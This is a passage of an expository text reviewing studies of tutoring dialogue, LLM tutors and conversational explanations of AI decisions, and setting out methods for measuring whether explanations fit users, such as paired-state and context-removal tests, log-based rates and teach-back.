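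Their example is a student who asks why the heart goes "lub, dub". One tutor might explain the heart's four chambers. Another might ask how many chambers the heart has, and the student might reply, "What's a chamber?" The first tutor would have confused this student from the opening sentence and not known it.

### Tutors who could not explain

Tutors do a lot of explaining, but Chi, Siler and colleagues (2001), in *Learning from human tutoring*, had reason to doubt that this is what makes tutoring work. Chi had gone through the record of one student's physics tutoring line by line. The student overcame only two of seven misconceptions. On one problem the student showed confusion six times, and the tutor ignored it five times. The tutor often gave long explanations that did not address the misconceptions.

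In the second of their two studies, Chi and colleagues let tutors prompt students who were studying a text about the heart, but not explain anything or tell them whether they were right. According to VanLehn and colleagues, the tutors did most of the talking when they tutored naturally, while the students did most of it under these rules. The students learned just as much from prompting alone as from natural tutoring.

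Chi and colleagues attribute this to longer, deeper stretches of scaffolding and to the students' own effort, since students read more of the text when the tutor would not explain it. Weaker readers got less from the reading.

If students learn as much without the tutor's explanations, a well-crafted explanation matters less than most explainers think, at least when the student has a text to consult. But the more interactive tutoring was no better than ordinary tutoring, which the interaction hypothesis did not predict. Both groups had a tutor to talk to, so the study cannot show whether either kind of tutoring works better than studying alone.

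### Reading the same content

VanLehn and colleagues found that tutoring came out ahead in six earlier experiments that did include such students. In all six, the comparison group had only read a text or sat through a lecture or demonstration. In six others, the comparison group also answered questions or solved problems, or had less interactive tutoring, and the more interactive tutoring was usually no better.

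Their own seven experiments used physics questions. One question was whether a car or a truck experiences the greater force in a head-on collision, and which one's motion changes more. The forces are equal, but the car's motion changes more because it is lighter. Students typed an answer. Some then discussed it with a tutor, which was either a physics teacher or one of two computer programs, including a version of AutoTutor. Others read a text covering the same points and revised their answer. To keep the content equal, the researchers had listed the points a good answer to each question should contain and the misconceptions the question was likely to bring out.

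| Students | Material | Experiments | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had taken college physics | Written for students like them | 1 and 3 | Tutoring and text came out equal |
| Had not taken college physics | Written for beginners | 6 and 7 | Tutoring and text came out equal |
| Had taken college physics | Tutoring compared with an ordinary textbook | 2 | Tutoring was better, and textbook readers did no better than students who had no teaching |
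| Had not taken college physics | Written for students who had | 4, and the weaker students in 5 | Tutoring was better |

In the fourth experiment, students who received spoken tutoring scored 1.64 standard deviations higher than those who read the text. If scores followed a bell curve, the average tutored student would have done better than about 95% of the readers. Few teaching methods have an effect nearly that large, but this one appeared only when the text was too advanced for its readers.

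LearnLab's *Interaction plateau*, an entry in a research wiki, names the general pattern. Some interaction is much better than passive reading, by about one standard deviation in the early experiments, but further interaction adds nothing. The last two physics experiments fit this pattern less well. In them, one group read the text without writing any answers and still generally did as well as the others. Its adjusted score on the multiple-choice test was 53%, compared with 47% to 50% for the groups that wrote answers or had a computer tutor, although these differences could easily be due to chance. Students who used one of the two tutoring programs did better than readers on a fill-in-the-blanks test, 54% to 45%, but not on the other two tests.

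VanLehn and colleagues explain their results with the zone of proximal development, the range of tasks that a person can manage with help but not alone. In their account, tutoring helps when the material falls within this zone and adds nothing when students can follow a text on their own. This explanation accounts for all seven experiments, but the researchers developed it after seeing the results, and they inferred how hard each set of materials was for each group. A stronger test would measure difficulty first and then predict when tutoring would help more than a text.

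The sixth and seventh experiments also suggest an easier remedy than dialogue. Beginners who had struggled with the advanced text needed a tutor, but beginners given material designed for them did not. Besides simplifying the wording, the researchers cut the number of principles and taught the prerequisites in seven short lessons beforehand. A designer who knows the audience and has the time and resources for this work may not need a conversation. But a chat assistant usually has to answer a stranger straight away, and asking may be the quickest way to find out what that person doesn't know.

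### Questions after each mistake

The physics programs of the 2000s could interpret only a limited range of replies. In *Turning Errors into Successes*, Asher, Cao and Carvalho (2026) compared dialogue and explanation using a current LLM, Gemini 3.5 Flash. They recruited 400 American adults who could not write an equation for a simple fencing problem and gave them three more problems to practise on. One was about a rectangular dog yard with sides *x* and *y*, enclosed by 500 feet of fencing and a 10-foot gate. The correct equation is 2*x* + 2*y* − 10 = 500.

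The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of four kinds of feedback. The first group saw the correct equation. The second also saw a standard explanation and a diagram. The third saw all of this and, after a mistake, two or three sentences from an LLM about that mistake. The fourth group chatted with an LLM tutor instructed to withhold the answer and ask questions that led towards it. If the person had not reached a correct equation after six replies, the tutor gave it.

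One participant in the fourth group began the gate problem with *x* + 2*y* = 500. The tutor asked what the perimeter would be without a gate, and the participant answered correctly. When the tutor asked how the gate changed things, the participant removed a whole side of length *x*. The tutor then asked whether the gate took up the entire side or only a 10-foot section, and the participant corrected the equation. The tutor could not have known from the first equation alone that the participant thought a gate replaced a side.

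Participants worked out the correct answer after 131 of their 206 mistakes, or 64%. Everyone then took a test without help. The table shows the average scores and the time spent practising.

| Feedback | Harder versions of the practised problems | A fence with one side missing, which nobody practised | A problem combining several features | Minutes of practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 41% | 66% | 46% | 6.8 |
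| Standard explanation | 48% | 64% | 41% | 6.8 |
| Personalised explanation | 42% | 60% | 36% | 7.3 |
| Questions from the tutor | 54% | 66% | 42% | 13.3 |

The personalised explanation did not reliably beat the standard one on any part of the test, and neither reliably beat seeing the answer. Margaret's explanation was both context-blind and single-turn. A personalised explanation fixes only the first of these faults. It responds to what the person wrote, but it is still a single-turn explanation. In this experiment, fixing the first fault alone brought no reliable gain. One possible reason is that the personal sentences were added to the standard explanation, so they may have been redundant or given people more to read. A personal explanation on its own might have done better.

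The tutored group scored 9 percentage points (0.24 standard deviations) higher on the practised skills than the average of the two explanation groups. They had no advantage on the other two problems.

The evidence for the 9-point gain is weak. Its *p*-value is .048, just under the usual threshold of .05, and the figures are compatible with a true gain of anything from almost nothing to about 18 points. The researchers also tested for a gain on three parts of the test. Even if the tutoring had no effect on any of them, there would be up to a 14% chance of at least one crossing the threshold. The comparison also favours the tutor, because the weak result for personalised explanations lowers the average that the tutored group is compared with. The tutored group scored only 6 points higher than the group given the standard explanation, a gap that could easily be due to chance in groups of about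 100.

However, Asher and colleagues had registered in advance a prediction that the tutoring would bring no benefit, so they were not looking for this result. The people who marked the answers did not know which group each participant was in.

Even if the gain is real, dialogue may not have caused it. The tutored group tried again after each mistake, worked through smaller steps and received encouraging replies, while the others moved on to the next problem. The tutored group also practised for nearly twice as long. The other groups could have spent those six extra minutes on several more problems and might have learned as much. Asher and colleagues acknowledge this, though they expect the tutor to keep its advantage among people with many gaps in their knowledge. They also point out that a program doesn't need an LLM to make people retry a problem until they get it right. A group that did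 this for the same amount of time, with no conversation, would help to show how much the tutor's questions contribute.

Within the tutored group, test scores were 0.41 standard deviations higher for each mistake a person corrected. This fits the idea that people learn by correcting their own mistakes, but those who could follow the tutor's hints probably understood the problems better to start with.

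The clearest advantage of tutoring was in how people felt. The tutored group found the session more interesting, less frustrating and less draining than the explanation groups did, despite its length. The gap in how draining people found it was larger for those who had scored lower at the start. Participants were paid, however, whereas someone with a question at home can quit after the second hint.

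### Telling a model to check understanding

Prompting is the easiest way to make an LLM more responsive. *Investigating Co-Constructive Behavior of Large Language Models in Explanation Dialogues* tests this approach by analysing conversations in which 277 people learned about black holes, the human sleep cycle or the board game Quarto from Llama 3.1, a 70-billion-parameter model released in 2024. In one version, the model was instructed only to explain the topic. In the other, it was given definitions of monitoring and scaffolding and instructed to use both. Both groups had a dialogue, so the experiment compares an ordinary chat with one designed to be more sensitive.

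| | Basic instructions | Detailed instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Messages sent by the user | 8.2 | 9.3 |
| Sentences in each reply | 17.8 | 12.0 |
| User's rating of how responsive the model was, out of 5 | 3.7 | 4.1 |
| Statements about the topic judged correctly | 75.1% | 74.6% |
| Questions about using the knowledge answered correctly | 67.0% | 69.5% |

With the detailed instructions, the model wrote shorter replies, checked what people already knew more often and asked more questions. People rated it as more responsive, sent more messages and explained more themselves, but they did not do reliably better on either test.

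The model was better at asking questions than at using the answers. When people show they haven't understood, a sensitive explainer would usually simplify. The researchers found 14 such moments in the conversations with detailed instructions and compared the reading difficulty of the explanations before and after. Difficulty fell by about 10% for sleep and 9% for black holes, but more than doubled for Quarto. The Quarto figure comes from only two moments, so it is weak evidence about board games, but the variation was large for every topic. One person talking to the basic version had to ask for smaller steps, writing, "Yeah, this is a lot can we take it bit by bit".

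The researchers suspect that the model was not capable enough, and that a stronger one might get better results from the same instructions. The interaction plateau also predicts this outcome. People in the basic condition could already ask whatever they liked and sent eight messages on average, so they may have had most of the benefit of a conversation before anybody improved it. The test may also have contributed, because it had 14 statements to agree or disagree with. Someone who knew nothing would get about half right by guessing, which leaves limited room for a difference to appear.

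The detailed instructions may also have helped some people and hurt others, which the average would not show. With these instructions, more people scored very well and more scored badly. People who explained more in their own words tended to score higher, though the link was weak. Some people may have engaged with the model's questions and gained from them, while others may have found them a distraction from what they wanted to know.

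### Talking about an AI's decision

These experiments dealt with explanations of subject matter. When a system explains its own output, the user has to decide whether to accept that output as well as understand it, and a persuasive conversation could make that decision harder.

Researchers in explainable AI have mostly expected people to benefit from talking about static explanations such as SHAP charts. In the experiment described in *May I Ask a Follow-up Question?* (2023), half the participants could question an AI system that human experts were secretly impersonating. The researchers wanted to measure what conversation adds before anyone built a chatbot, so their design captures the value of talking to an expert. *Conversational Explanations* (2025) presents a real system for people without AI expertise, which its developers describe as the first to hold free-form conversations about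 static explanations. They also cite earlier work in which conversational explanations improved people's productivity and sentence quality in scientific writing.

He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju (2025), in *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?*, studied whether people could tell when to trust an AI system. Each of 306 participants judged ten loan applications as a loan officer would, first alone and then after seeing an AI's recommendation. One group saw only the recommendation. A second could also explore five kinds of explanation on a dashboard. A third reached the same explanations through a scripted chat with buttons. A fourth used a version of this chat that highlighted the factors the participant had relied on. A fifth could type any question to a GPT-4-based assistant, which chose suitable explanations and put them into words.

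The AI was right 70% of the time, so a good loan officer would sometimes overrule it. The most revealing figure is how often people kept their own correct answer when the AI was wrong.

| What participants had besides the recommendation | Kept a right answer when the AI was wrong | Accuracy | Minutes spent on the study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 57% | 62% | 22 |
| Dashboard | 29% | 65% | 34 |
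| Scripted chat | 23% | 67% | 52 |
| Scripted chat about the user's own reasons | 26% | 64% | 45 |
| LLM assistant | 11% | 63% | 62 |

Every kind of explanation, including the non-conversational dashboard, made people more likely to give up a right answer. On this measure, the scripted chats did not differ significantly from the dashboard, but the LLM assistant was significantly worse. Accuracy did not differ reliably between the groups, and every group would have done better by accepting every recommendation. Relying more on the AI helped when it was right and hurt when it was wrong.

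People who used the LLM assistant also understood the system less well. The researchers asked participants to name the three factors they thought mattered most, then compared their answers with the system's ranking, calculated with SHAP. People who used the LLM assistant matched the ranking less closely than those who used the dashboard or a scripted chat, although they spent the longest on the task.

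He and colleagues suggest that the explanations created an illusion of explanatory depth, the common tendency of people to think they understand how something works better than they do. This is plausible, and it would explain why a fluent assistant did the most damage. But they did not measure the illusion, and people may instead have taken a long, articulate answer as a sign that the recommendation was sound, without feeling that they understood it. The result needs repeating, because the researchers added the LLM group as a follow-up after registering their plans, and each person saw only a few wrong recommendations.

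If this result holds up, it limits how much dialogue can improve explanations of a system's output. An assistant that answers every question about why an applicant looks risky gives the loan officer more reasons to agree and few to object. Drawing attention to the officer's own reasons was meant to counter this but had no clear effect. The assistant might have to volunteer the case against the recommendation, or say where the system tends to fail.

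### Users who do not take part

Most of these experiments made people converse. The tutor in the fencing study began a chat after every answer, and participants in the loan study had to look at explanations before moving on. Outside a laboratory, people can choose not to reply.

Asher and colleagues describe a two-year trial by Oreopoulos and Low of Khanmigo, an LLM tutor, in 18 American middle schools. Nearly every student tried it, but the median student used it in only 17% of the sessions in which they made mistakes. Of the messages students sent, 14.5% contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. Test scores rose by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations a year, roughly what students gain from the same practice website without the tutor. Students had too little dialogue with the tutor to benefit much from it, so the trial shows more about the uptake of dialogue than about its effects.

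Some users stay quiet because they don't know what to ask. Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation*, built a system that explains why a plan cannot meet all of someone's goals, such as cooking dinner on the evening of a child's sports match. When they tested it with members of the public, many struggled to put questions into words, asked only a narrow range of them and used the explanations less than intended, so the researchers had the system suggest questions.

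Those who do take part benefit unequally. *Learning Through Dialogue* (Furniturewala, Yeo and Jaidka, 2026) analysed 397 conversations in which 152 people discussed politics in the United States or India with a chatbot. The chatbot drew on news articles, asked open questions and did not give final answers. Participants answered the same questions about their knowledge and confidence before and after.

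Longer conversations went with larger gains in knowledge among people who used more words of reflection, such as "realize" and "understand", and among people who felt able to understand and take part in politics. For everyone else, length made no reliable difference. Long discussions may mainly help people who already know how to use them, although reflective people may also have chosen to talk for longer when they were learning something.

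The more of its replies the chatbot devoted to explaining, the more confident people became, but they did not learn reliably more. Furniturewala and colleagues conclude that explanations improve knowledge by engaging people, although in their own estimate the link from more explanation through engagement to knowledge is negative. A chatbot that explains a great deal may leave its user with less thinking to do, as Chi and colleagues' silent tutors would suggest. Or the measure of engagement, which counts words of reasoning and doubt, may partly reflect people struggling. The study did not randomly vary the amount of explanation, so the data cannot show which reading is right.

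### When a conversation is worth the time

VanLehn and colleagues suggest three ways dialogue could help students with material that is too advanced for them. The tutor may supply something that the text takes for granted, such as the practice of analysing horizontal and vertical motion separately. The student may pay closer attention when they have to answer a tutor's questions than when they are reading and their mind can wander. Or the student may remember a point better after trying to produce it and being corrected than after reading it.

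Research on recorded lessons suggests that some of the benefit of dialogue does not depend on taking part in it. Chi, Kang and Yaghmourian found in *Why students learn more from dialogue* that pairs of students learned more from watching videos of tutoring than from watching videos of lectures, and could learn as much as the students in the videos. The recorded tutor was responding to someone else's difficulties and could not make the viewers answer. The viewers could help each other, but other researchers have found the same advantage when people watched alone. VanLehn and colleagues also describe an experiment in which adding probing questions to a recorded lecture made it more effective than tutoring, although the questions may have added content.

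A writer can therefore put part of a dialogue into a single explanation. In the message to the mortgage holder, the writer could have asked her to work out the effect of an extra $5,000 before giving the answer. The writer could also have addressed a mistake she was likely to make by mentioning that many people wrongly think the bank collects all its interest first. These additions take the reader a few seconds and do not require her to type anything.

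In a dialogue, an explainer can discover that a particular person lacks something the explanation assumes. A writer cannot do this through a text alone. The evidence for dialogue is strongest where people have such gaps, among beginners who faced material beyond their preparation. But gaps can go unnoticed in conversation too, as in the medical study, where participants left out symptoms and the models did not ask about them. Asher and colleagues also expect little benefit for people who could solve the problem alone, or for people so far behind that even the smaller questions overwhelm them.

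Kimi falls between these extremes, so a few questions are likely to help her more than another explanation. A short message telling Margaret to mention the high readings to her doctor might have helped her as much as a conversation. The loan officer needs a conversation more to find out when the system is wrong than to learn how it works. An assistant that only answers questions may never bring up those cases.

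The fencing study suggests that a good time to start a conversation is after the user has tried something and failed. The system can let the user make an attempt and ask questions only if they fail. This avoids unnecessary conversation with people who would learn as much by reading, although none of these experiments compared this approach with holding a conversation from the start.

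## How to measure whether explanations fit the user

A developer can't tell from accuracy alone whether waiting for a failed attempt works better than starting with a conversation. Most evaluations score single replies, but Margaret's app and Kimi's tutor failed in how their replies related to what came before.

### What a score for one reply leaves out

Kimi's tutor gave her the same correct explanation three times. A reviewer who sees each reply with only the equation has no reason to score them differently, even though the third was the worst because the first two had already failed. Margaret's message would also pass such a review, since all three of its figures were true.

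Ratings have the same weakness if people rate explanations out of context. Mathur and Desai object that XAI evaluations usually present an explanation in isolation and ask people to rate it or make a decision with it. An explanation affects people differently when it follows a frustrating exchange. *VeriSim* (2026), which presents a framework for testing medical AI on patients who communicate badly, similarly treats medical exam questions as a valid test of what a model knows but a poor test of how it would handle a consultation.

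A fuller evaluation follows an explanation through five stages: whether the system correctly identified the user's state, whether its reply depended on that state, what the user did next, what they understood, and what they did later. Measuring each stage separately helps a developer find the fault, because a tutoring system that fails to detect confusion needs a different fix from one that detects it but doesn't adapt.

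### Whether the system read the user correctly

This measurement needs messages for which the developer already knows the right reading. People can label them, but labellers work from the same text as the system and may miss the same things. A short test of what the user understood at that moment gives a better standard, where practical. The developer then needs two scores for the system, the share of confused messages it catches and the share of other messages it wrongly flags.

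*MisconceptDialogue* (Lee, Woo and colleagues, 2026) shows what can happen without the second score. The study had five small open models judge whether a student's latest answer in a tutoring conversation was wrong. On the two datasets where every answer was wrong, all five models scored higher when they saw the whole conversation instead of only the last message. On the third dataset, which also contained right answers, all five scored lower because the extra context made them more likely to call any answer wrong. They called 80% of answers wrong, up from 56%. They caught more of the wrong answers but recognised only 20% of the right ones, down from 44%. A benchmark made up entirely of confused users would therefore reward a system that treats everybody as confused.

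Noticing a mistake is also different from knowing what caused it, so developers should score detection and diagnosis separately. Of the five models, Mistral-7B was the best at spotting mistakes in the mixed dataset but the worst at choosing which of 55 common algebra misconceptions caused them. Its best diagnosis result was 25.5%, compared with 54.5% for Qwen3.5-9B. Kimi's tutor would have scored well on detection, since it noticed every error she made.

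### The paired-state test

A system can read the user correctly and then ignore what it found. The paired-state test that Liu and colleagues used on tutors checks for this. A full version has six steps:

1. Take a real conversation and cut it off after a message that shows the user's state.
2. Write a second version of that message that shows a different state, and leave the rest of the conversation alone.
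3. Before generating any replies, write down what must change in the reply and what must stay the same.
4. Write a paraphrase of the original message that keeps its meaning and changes about as many words as the edit did.
5. Generate several replies to each of the three versions. Have raters who do not know which version a reply answers check it for the required change.
6. Subtract the rate of the required change after the paraphrase from the rate after the edit.

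Suppose the mortgage holder has just learned that $1,000 of her first payment was interest and $199 reduced her debt. In the original version, she types, "So if I owe less, I'll pay less interest," and the reply should move on. In the edited version, she types, "So the bank takes all its interest first," and the reply must correct that rule and show why it is wrong with a new example or a smaller step. The $1,000 and $199 must be the same in both versions. A paraphrase of the original message might be, "So my interest goes down when my debt does."

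The edit has to be small, or the developer cannot tell which difference mattered. *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (2026) describes a test in which simulated users give a wrong detail and later correct it. An LLM checked each edit and accepted it only if it replaced one value and left the rest of the sentence intact. It rejected a change from "48" to "48 of her closest friends", which adds information rather than only replacing the value.

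Writing down the required change in advance stops a developer from accepting any difference as a sign of sensitivity. The idea comes from software testing. *Beyond Accuracy* (2020) introduced CheckList, a method for testing language software. It separates tests where an edit should not affect the output from tests where the edit should change the output in a specified direction. A paired-state test needs both kinds, because the explanation should change while its facts stay the same.

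The paraphrase matters because models react to almost any change of wording. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, changed the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and the model's answer changed in 14.9% of them. Rewording a single sentence without changing its meaning altered 14.1% of the answers, so the gender result is not good evidence of bias on its own. The researchers then repeated an earlier study that had found models sensitive to patients' gender and writing style. With paraphrases as the baseline, only 5 of 120 tests remained significant. The same control left a clear gender bias when models guessed people's occupations from short biographies.

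In the mortgage case, suppose that 7 of 10 replies to the edited message rework the explanation, as do 6 of 10 replies to the paraphrase. The assistant reworks most of its explanations whichever message it receives, and her misunderstanding accounts for perhaps one reply in ten. Scoring the two halves of each pair together also avoids mistaking frequent reworking for sensitivity to the user. Liu and colleagues report the share of pairs in which a tutor both moved on with a student who understood and reworked the explanation for one who did not, so a tutor cannot score well by always simplifying.

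Some systems receive the user's state as a separate note, such as one from a student record. The equivalent test is to supply a false note. *PresenceBench* (Arroyo Gallego, Ruiz Moreno and colleagues, 2026) gave four recent models a description, in percentages, of how ready, focused and steady the user was. The description was correct in some conversations, belonged to a different state in others, and was absent in the rest. Human raters tended to prefer replies written with a correct description to those written without one, clearly so in three of eight comparisons, but they did not reliably prefer them to replies written with a wrong one. The improvement may have come from the instruction to adapt that accompanied the percentages, or from the extra context. With about 30 pairs in each comparison, the study was too small to rule out a real benefit from the correct state. Its researchers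 work for the company that developed the description.

Lee and colleagues similarly gave some tutors the correct diagnosis of a student's misconception and others a wrong one. The share of students who then solved a new problem was nearly the same in both groups. A developer who had compared the correct diagnosis only with no diagnosis could have missed this.

### The context-removal test

The paired-state test changes what the user says. The context-removal test deletes information the system already has, such as a record of earlier mistakes, and checks whether the reply changes.

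Borchers and Shou (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Match Tutoring System Adaptivity?*, tested three LLMs on 75 moments from sessions in which ten children solved equations with an algebra program called Lynnette while a parent helped. The models were asked to suggest messages the parent could send. The full prompt contained the equation and five kinds of information: the child's correct steps, the incorrect steps, Lynnette's recommended next step, the skills involved and any hints on display. For each moment, the researchers also made five prompts that each left out one kind of information. The three models responded to all six versions, producing 1,350 outputs.

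To compare outputs, the researchers used a model that turns a text into a list of 3,072 numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. They measured the average distance between outputs written with a piece of information and outputs written without it. Then they shuffled the two sets together and split them at random 1,000 times to see how large a distance chance would produce. The table shows how many standard deviations the real distance was above or below the average random one.

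| Information removed | Llama3-8B | Llama3-70B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct steps | −1.86 | 0.19 | −1.66 |
| Incorrect steps | −1.21 | 2.36 | 0.33 |
| Recommended next step | −0.75 | −1.39 | −1.68 |
| Hints | −1.97 | −1.88 | −2.16 |
| Skills involved | −2.00 | −1.37 | −1.90 |

Only one of the fifteen results was significant. Llama3-70B's suggestions changed when the child's incorrect steps were missing (*p* = .035). Borchers and Shou conclude that even the best model barely matched the adaptivity of older tutoring programs.

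These results are weak evidence about whether the models used the deleted information. If none of the deletions had any effect, fifteen independent tests would still have a 54% chance of producing at least one significant result, so the finding for Llama3-70B could be due to chance. The other fourteen results do not show that the models ignored the information. Shuffling mixes outputs about different equations, so the random distances also include differences between problems. A model could respond to a missing hint and still fall below that baseline, which is probably why most of the figures are negative. The pieces of information also overlap, so a model that can still see the recommended next step loses little when the hint is deleted.

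A better baseline is how much the replies vary when nothing has changed. *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task* (2026) uses one for questions with definite answers. The researchers ran each prompt ten times and kept it only if at least 70% of the usable runs gave the same answer. Then they deleted one segment and ran the prompt again. The effect of the segment is

(*c* − *c*′) / *c*,

where *c* is the share of the original runs that gave the usual answer and *c*′ is the share that still gave it after the deletion. Negative values count as zero.

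This is close to what David needed. If the travel assistant recommends the same park in 9 of 10 runs, but in only 3 of 10 after the developer deletes his remark about travelling with a child, the effect is (0.9 − 0.3) / 0.9, or 0.67. The developer would have to delete every trace of the child, including any later mention of a pushchair. As a control, the developer could delete a remark unrelated to the trip instead. If the park is then recommended just as rarely, the assistant is reacting to any change in the conversation.

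The test can show that a reply depends on a piece of context, but not that it uses the context helpfully. A separate rating of the reply's quality cannot fill this gap. Borchers and Shou also ran the suggestions through a classifier trained to recognise good tutoring. It classified 68% of Llama3-8B's responses to errors as sound, compared with 55% for GPT-4o and 47% for Llama3-70B, though the margins of error were wide. When a child was stuck on 4*x* − 2 = 6, Llama3-8B suggested that the parent say, "Tell me what you think you should do next to solve for x." That is sensible advice for nearly any equation, so a rater who saw only the reply could not tell whether it depended on this one.

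### What the user does next

Once a system is in use, the developer can check the logs for signs that explanations don't fit the user. Four rates cover most of the problems described in the earlier sections.

| Measure | Definition | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Repair rate | Of the misunderstandings that come to light, the share that user and system clear up, with evidence such as a correct use of the point | An "ok" is not evidence. |
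| Re-confusion rate | Of the confused messages that have a later message in the same conversation, the share where the next one is confused too | Users who leave drop out of the count. |
| Repeated-explanation rate | Of the replies to confused users who have already had an explanation, the share that add no new example, step, fact or question | New wording can disguise an old explanation. |
| Abandonment rate | Of the conversations in which a misunderstanding comes to light, the share that end before anyone clears it up | The user may have found the answer elsewhere. |

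Kimi's session has a repeated-explanation rate of 100% because the second and third replies both copied the first. A developer needs all four rates because improving one can hide a failure in another. For example, a tutor could lower the re-confusion rate by giving away the answer or by tiring its students out.

These measures most easily go wrong when the user stops replying. The log of Margaret's evening contains a question, a prompt reply and no complaint. A developer who counted every conversation without a further question as resolved would record hers as a success. The true outcome is unknown, so an honest report would give the success rate as a range. Sharmin and colleagues calculated a re-confusion rate of 26% after excluding the 194 confused messages that ended a conversation. The rate would be 23% if the student had understood in all 194 cases and 33% if the student had still been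 lost in all of them.

A developer can narrow the range by contacting a random sample of the people who went quiet. Margaret's app could have asked her a few days later whether she had spoken to her doctor. Some people will ignore that message too, but getting some answers is better than making an assumption about everyone.

The numbers needed for a fair comparison are larger than many studies manage. Suppose a developer hopes that a new version will cut re-confusion from 26% to 20%. The usual requirements are a 5% significance level and 80% power, meaning that the test would detect a real fall of this size four times out of five. The number of confusion episodes needed for each version is approximately

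*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²,

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two rates and 7.85 comes from the chosen significance level and power. With 0.26 and 0.20 this gives 7.85 × 0.3524 / 0.0036, or about 770 episodes per version. At the rate in Sharmin and colleagues' logs, where about one exchange in ten supplied an episode, the developer would need some 15,000 exchanges in all. To detect a fall of only 3 points, each version would need about 3,200 episodes.

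Even 770 is too low, because the formula assumes that episodes are independent. The 1,718 episodes in the tutoring logs came from 152 students, about 11 each, and a student who struggles once is likely to struggle again. If episodes from the same student have a correlation of 0.05, each version needs about 50% more episodes, or nearly 1,170.

A better explainer can also make the re-confusion rate look worse. Among 100 confused users, 50 might have easy problems and 50 hard ones. If 5 of the first group and 21 of the second become confused again, the rate is 26%. If a new version then explains the easy points so well that they no longer confuse anyone, only the 50 hard cases remain. If 21 of those users become confused again, the rate rises to 42%, although fewer people are confused twice. To avoid this, the developer can randomly choose which version answers when a user first shows confusion,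 so that both versions face the same mix of problems. The developer can also count repeated confusion per conversation started.

### What the user understands

Logs contain signs of understanding, but checking it directly requires a question the user can get wrong. Clinicians often use teach-back, in which patients restate the explanation in their own words. If something is missing or wrong, the clinician explains it differently and asks again. Clinicians usually phrase the request as a check on their own explanation. A nurse might say, "I want to be sure I explained that properly. What will you tell your doctor?"

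To turn teach-back into a measurement, the developer lists the essential points before reading any answers. Margaret needs to understand that her blood pressure has been too high and that she has been missing doses. Her answer scores one point for each. The rater separately records anything false she adds, such as a belief that she should double tomorrow's tablets, because a single total would hide such errors, which are more dangerous than omissions.

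In a chat, users can scroll up and copy the explanation, so asking them to restate it may not show whether they understood it. Answers about what they will do or say next are harder to copy. Teach-back also makes people think about the content, which may improve their understanding. A developer who compares two versions of an explanation should therefore use teach-back with both groups, or the check itself may produce the difference.

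Transfer questions require the user to apply an explanation to a case it did not cover. After learning to solve 2*x* + 3 = 11, Kimi might get *x*/4 − 1 = 2, where the same reasoning means adding before multiplying. She would fail if she had only memorised "subtract, then divide", so the problem tests whether she knows why the procedure works. Changing only the numbers in the original equation would test whether she can follow the procedure. Asking again a week later tests how much she has retained.

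These questions suit explanations of a subject. To test an explanation of a system's own decision, a developer can ask the user to predict what the system would do in a slightly different case. The rejected loan applicant could predict whether the bank's model would have accepted her without the missed payment, and the bank could run the model to check. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) reports that people predicted a model's answers more accurately, and with more confidence, after reading its explanation of an earlier one. The size of the gain depended on how the researchers had altered the questions, so a developer has to choose the altered cases as carefully as the explanations. Accurate predictions do not prove that an explanation is faithful, since a made-up reason can lead to the right guess.

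Confidence is worth recording because how well people think they understand can differ from how well they do on a test. Before the test, the user estimates how many of ten questions they will get right. Someone who expects eight and gets five has a gap of three. Averages can hide such gaps, so a developer should count the people who were both confident and wrong. Satisfaction ratings are no substitute, since the fencing tutor and the more attentive version of Llama 3.1 both got better ratings without clearly teaching people more.

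### What the user goes on to do

Margaret's explanation was meant to lead to a conversation with her doctor, so the most direct measure of its success is whether that conversation happened. Developers are less likely to have this measure than any other, because the conversation happens later and elsewhere. *DischargeSim* (2025), a benchmark in which LLMs explain care to simulated patients being discharged from hospital, leaves real patients' feedback and long-term behaviour to future work.

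The developer has to define the action before the test, just as they define the required change before a paired-state test. For Margaret, the action is raising the warning at her next appointment. For the loan applicant, it is sending her dispute to the right office, and for the mortgage holder, it is asking her bank about fees before she pays extra. The user can report the action in a follow-up message, or the clinic or bank can confirm it with the user's permission.

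An explanation is only one influence on what people do. Margaret might stay silent after a good explanation because the appointment was short, or speak up after a poor one because her daughter came along. Only a comparison between randomly assigned groups can separate the explanation's effect from these other influences. One group should receive the warning without an explanation, since some people would act on the warning alone. The measure must also account for whether the action was right for that person. A mortgage holder who learns about the fee and decides against the extra payment has used the explanation well, but a developer who counted only payments would record a failure.

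### A system that is 96% accurate

Suppose a company is testing a successor to Margaret's app. It sets a target for each measure and then collects the results below. All the figures are invented.

| Measure | Result | Target | Met? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy: pharmacists find no false statement | 480 of 500 replies (96%) | At least 95% | Yes |
| Recognising confusion: the app flags messages that readers labelled as confused | 164 of 200 (82%), with 6% of other messages wrongly flagged | At least 80%, with at most 10% wrongly flagged | Yes |
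| Paired-state test: the reply reworks the explanation | 66 of 200 (33%) after a confused edit, 52 of 200 (26%) after a paraphrase | A difference of at least 50 points | No |
| Re-confusion among confused users who wrote again | 18 of 90 (20%) | At most 25% | Yes |
| Abandonment: confused users who wrote nothing more | 110 of 200 (55%) | At most 20% | No |
| Teach-back: the user can say what to tell the doctor | 54 of 120 (45%) | At least 80% | No |

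The pharmacists saw one reply at a time. A true list of readings is true whether or not the user follows it, so their work could not have revealed the three failures.

A better detector would achieve little, because the app already recognises four out of five confused messages. But the app hardly uses what it detects, since the difference in the paired-state test is only 7 points, which could be due to chance. The company should work on how the app changes its reply when it detects confusion.

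The re-confusion rate looks reassuring only because it leaves out the 110 confused users who had left. If none of them was still confused, the rate among all 200 would be 9%, and if all of them were, it would be 64%. The 25% target lies between the two, so the company cannot tell whether it has met the target. In the teach-back group, 102 of the 120 users (85%) had said beforehand that they understood. A company that asked only that question would have released the app. It will take months to find out what these users tell their doctors, and until then the teach-back score is the best available guide.

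### Judges that disagree about success

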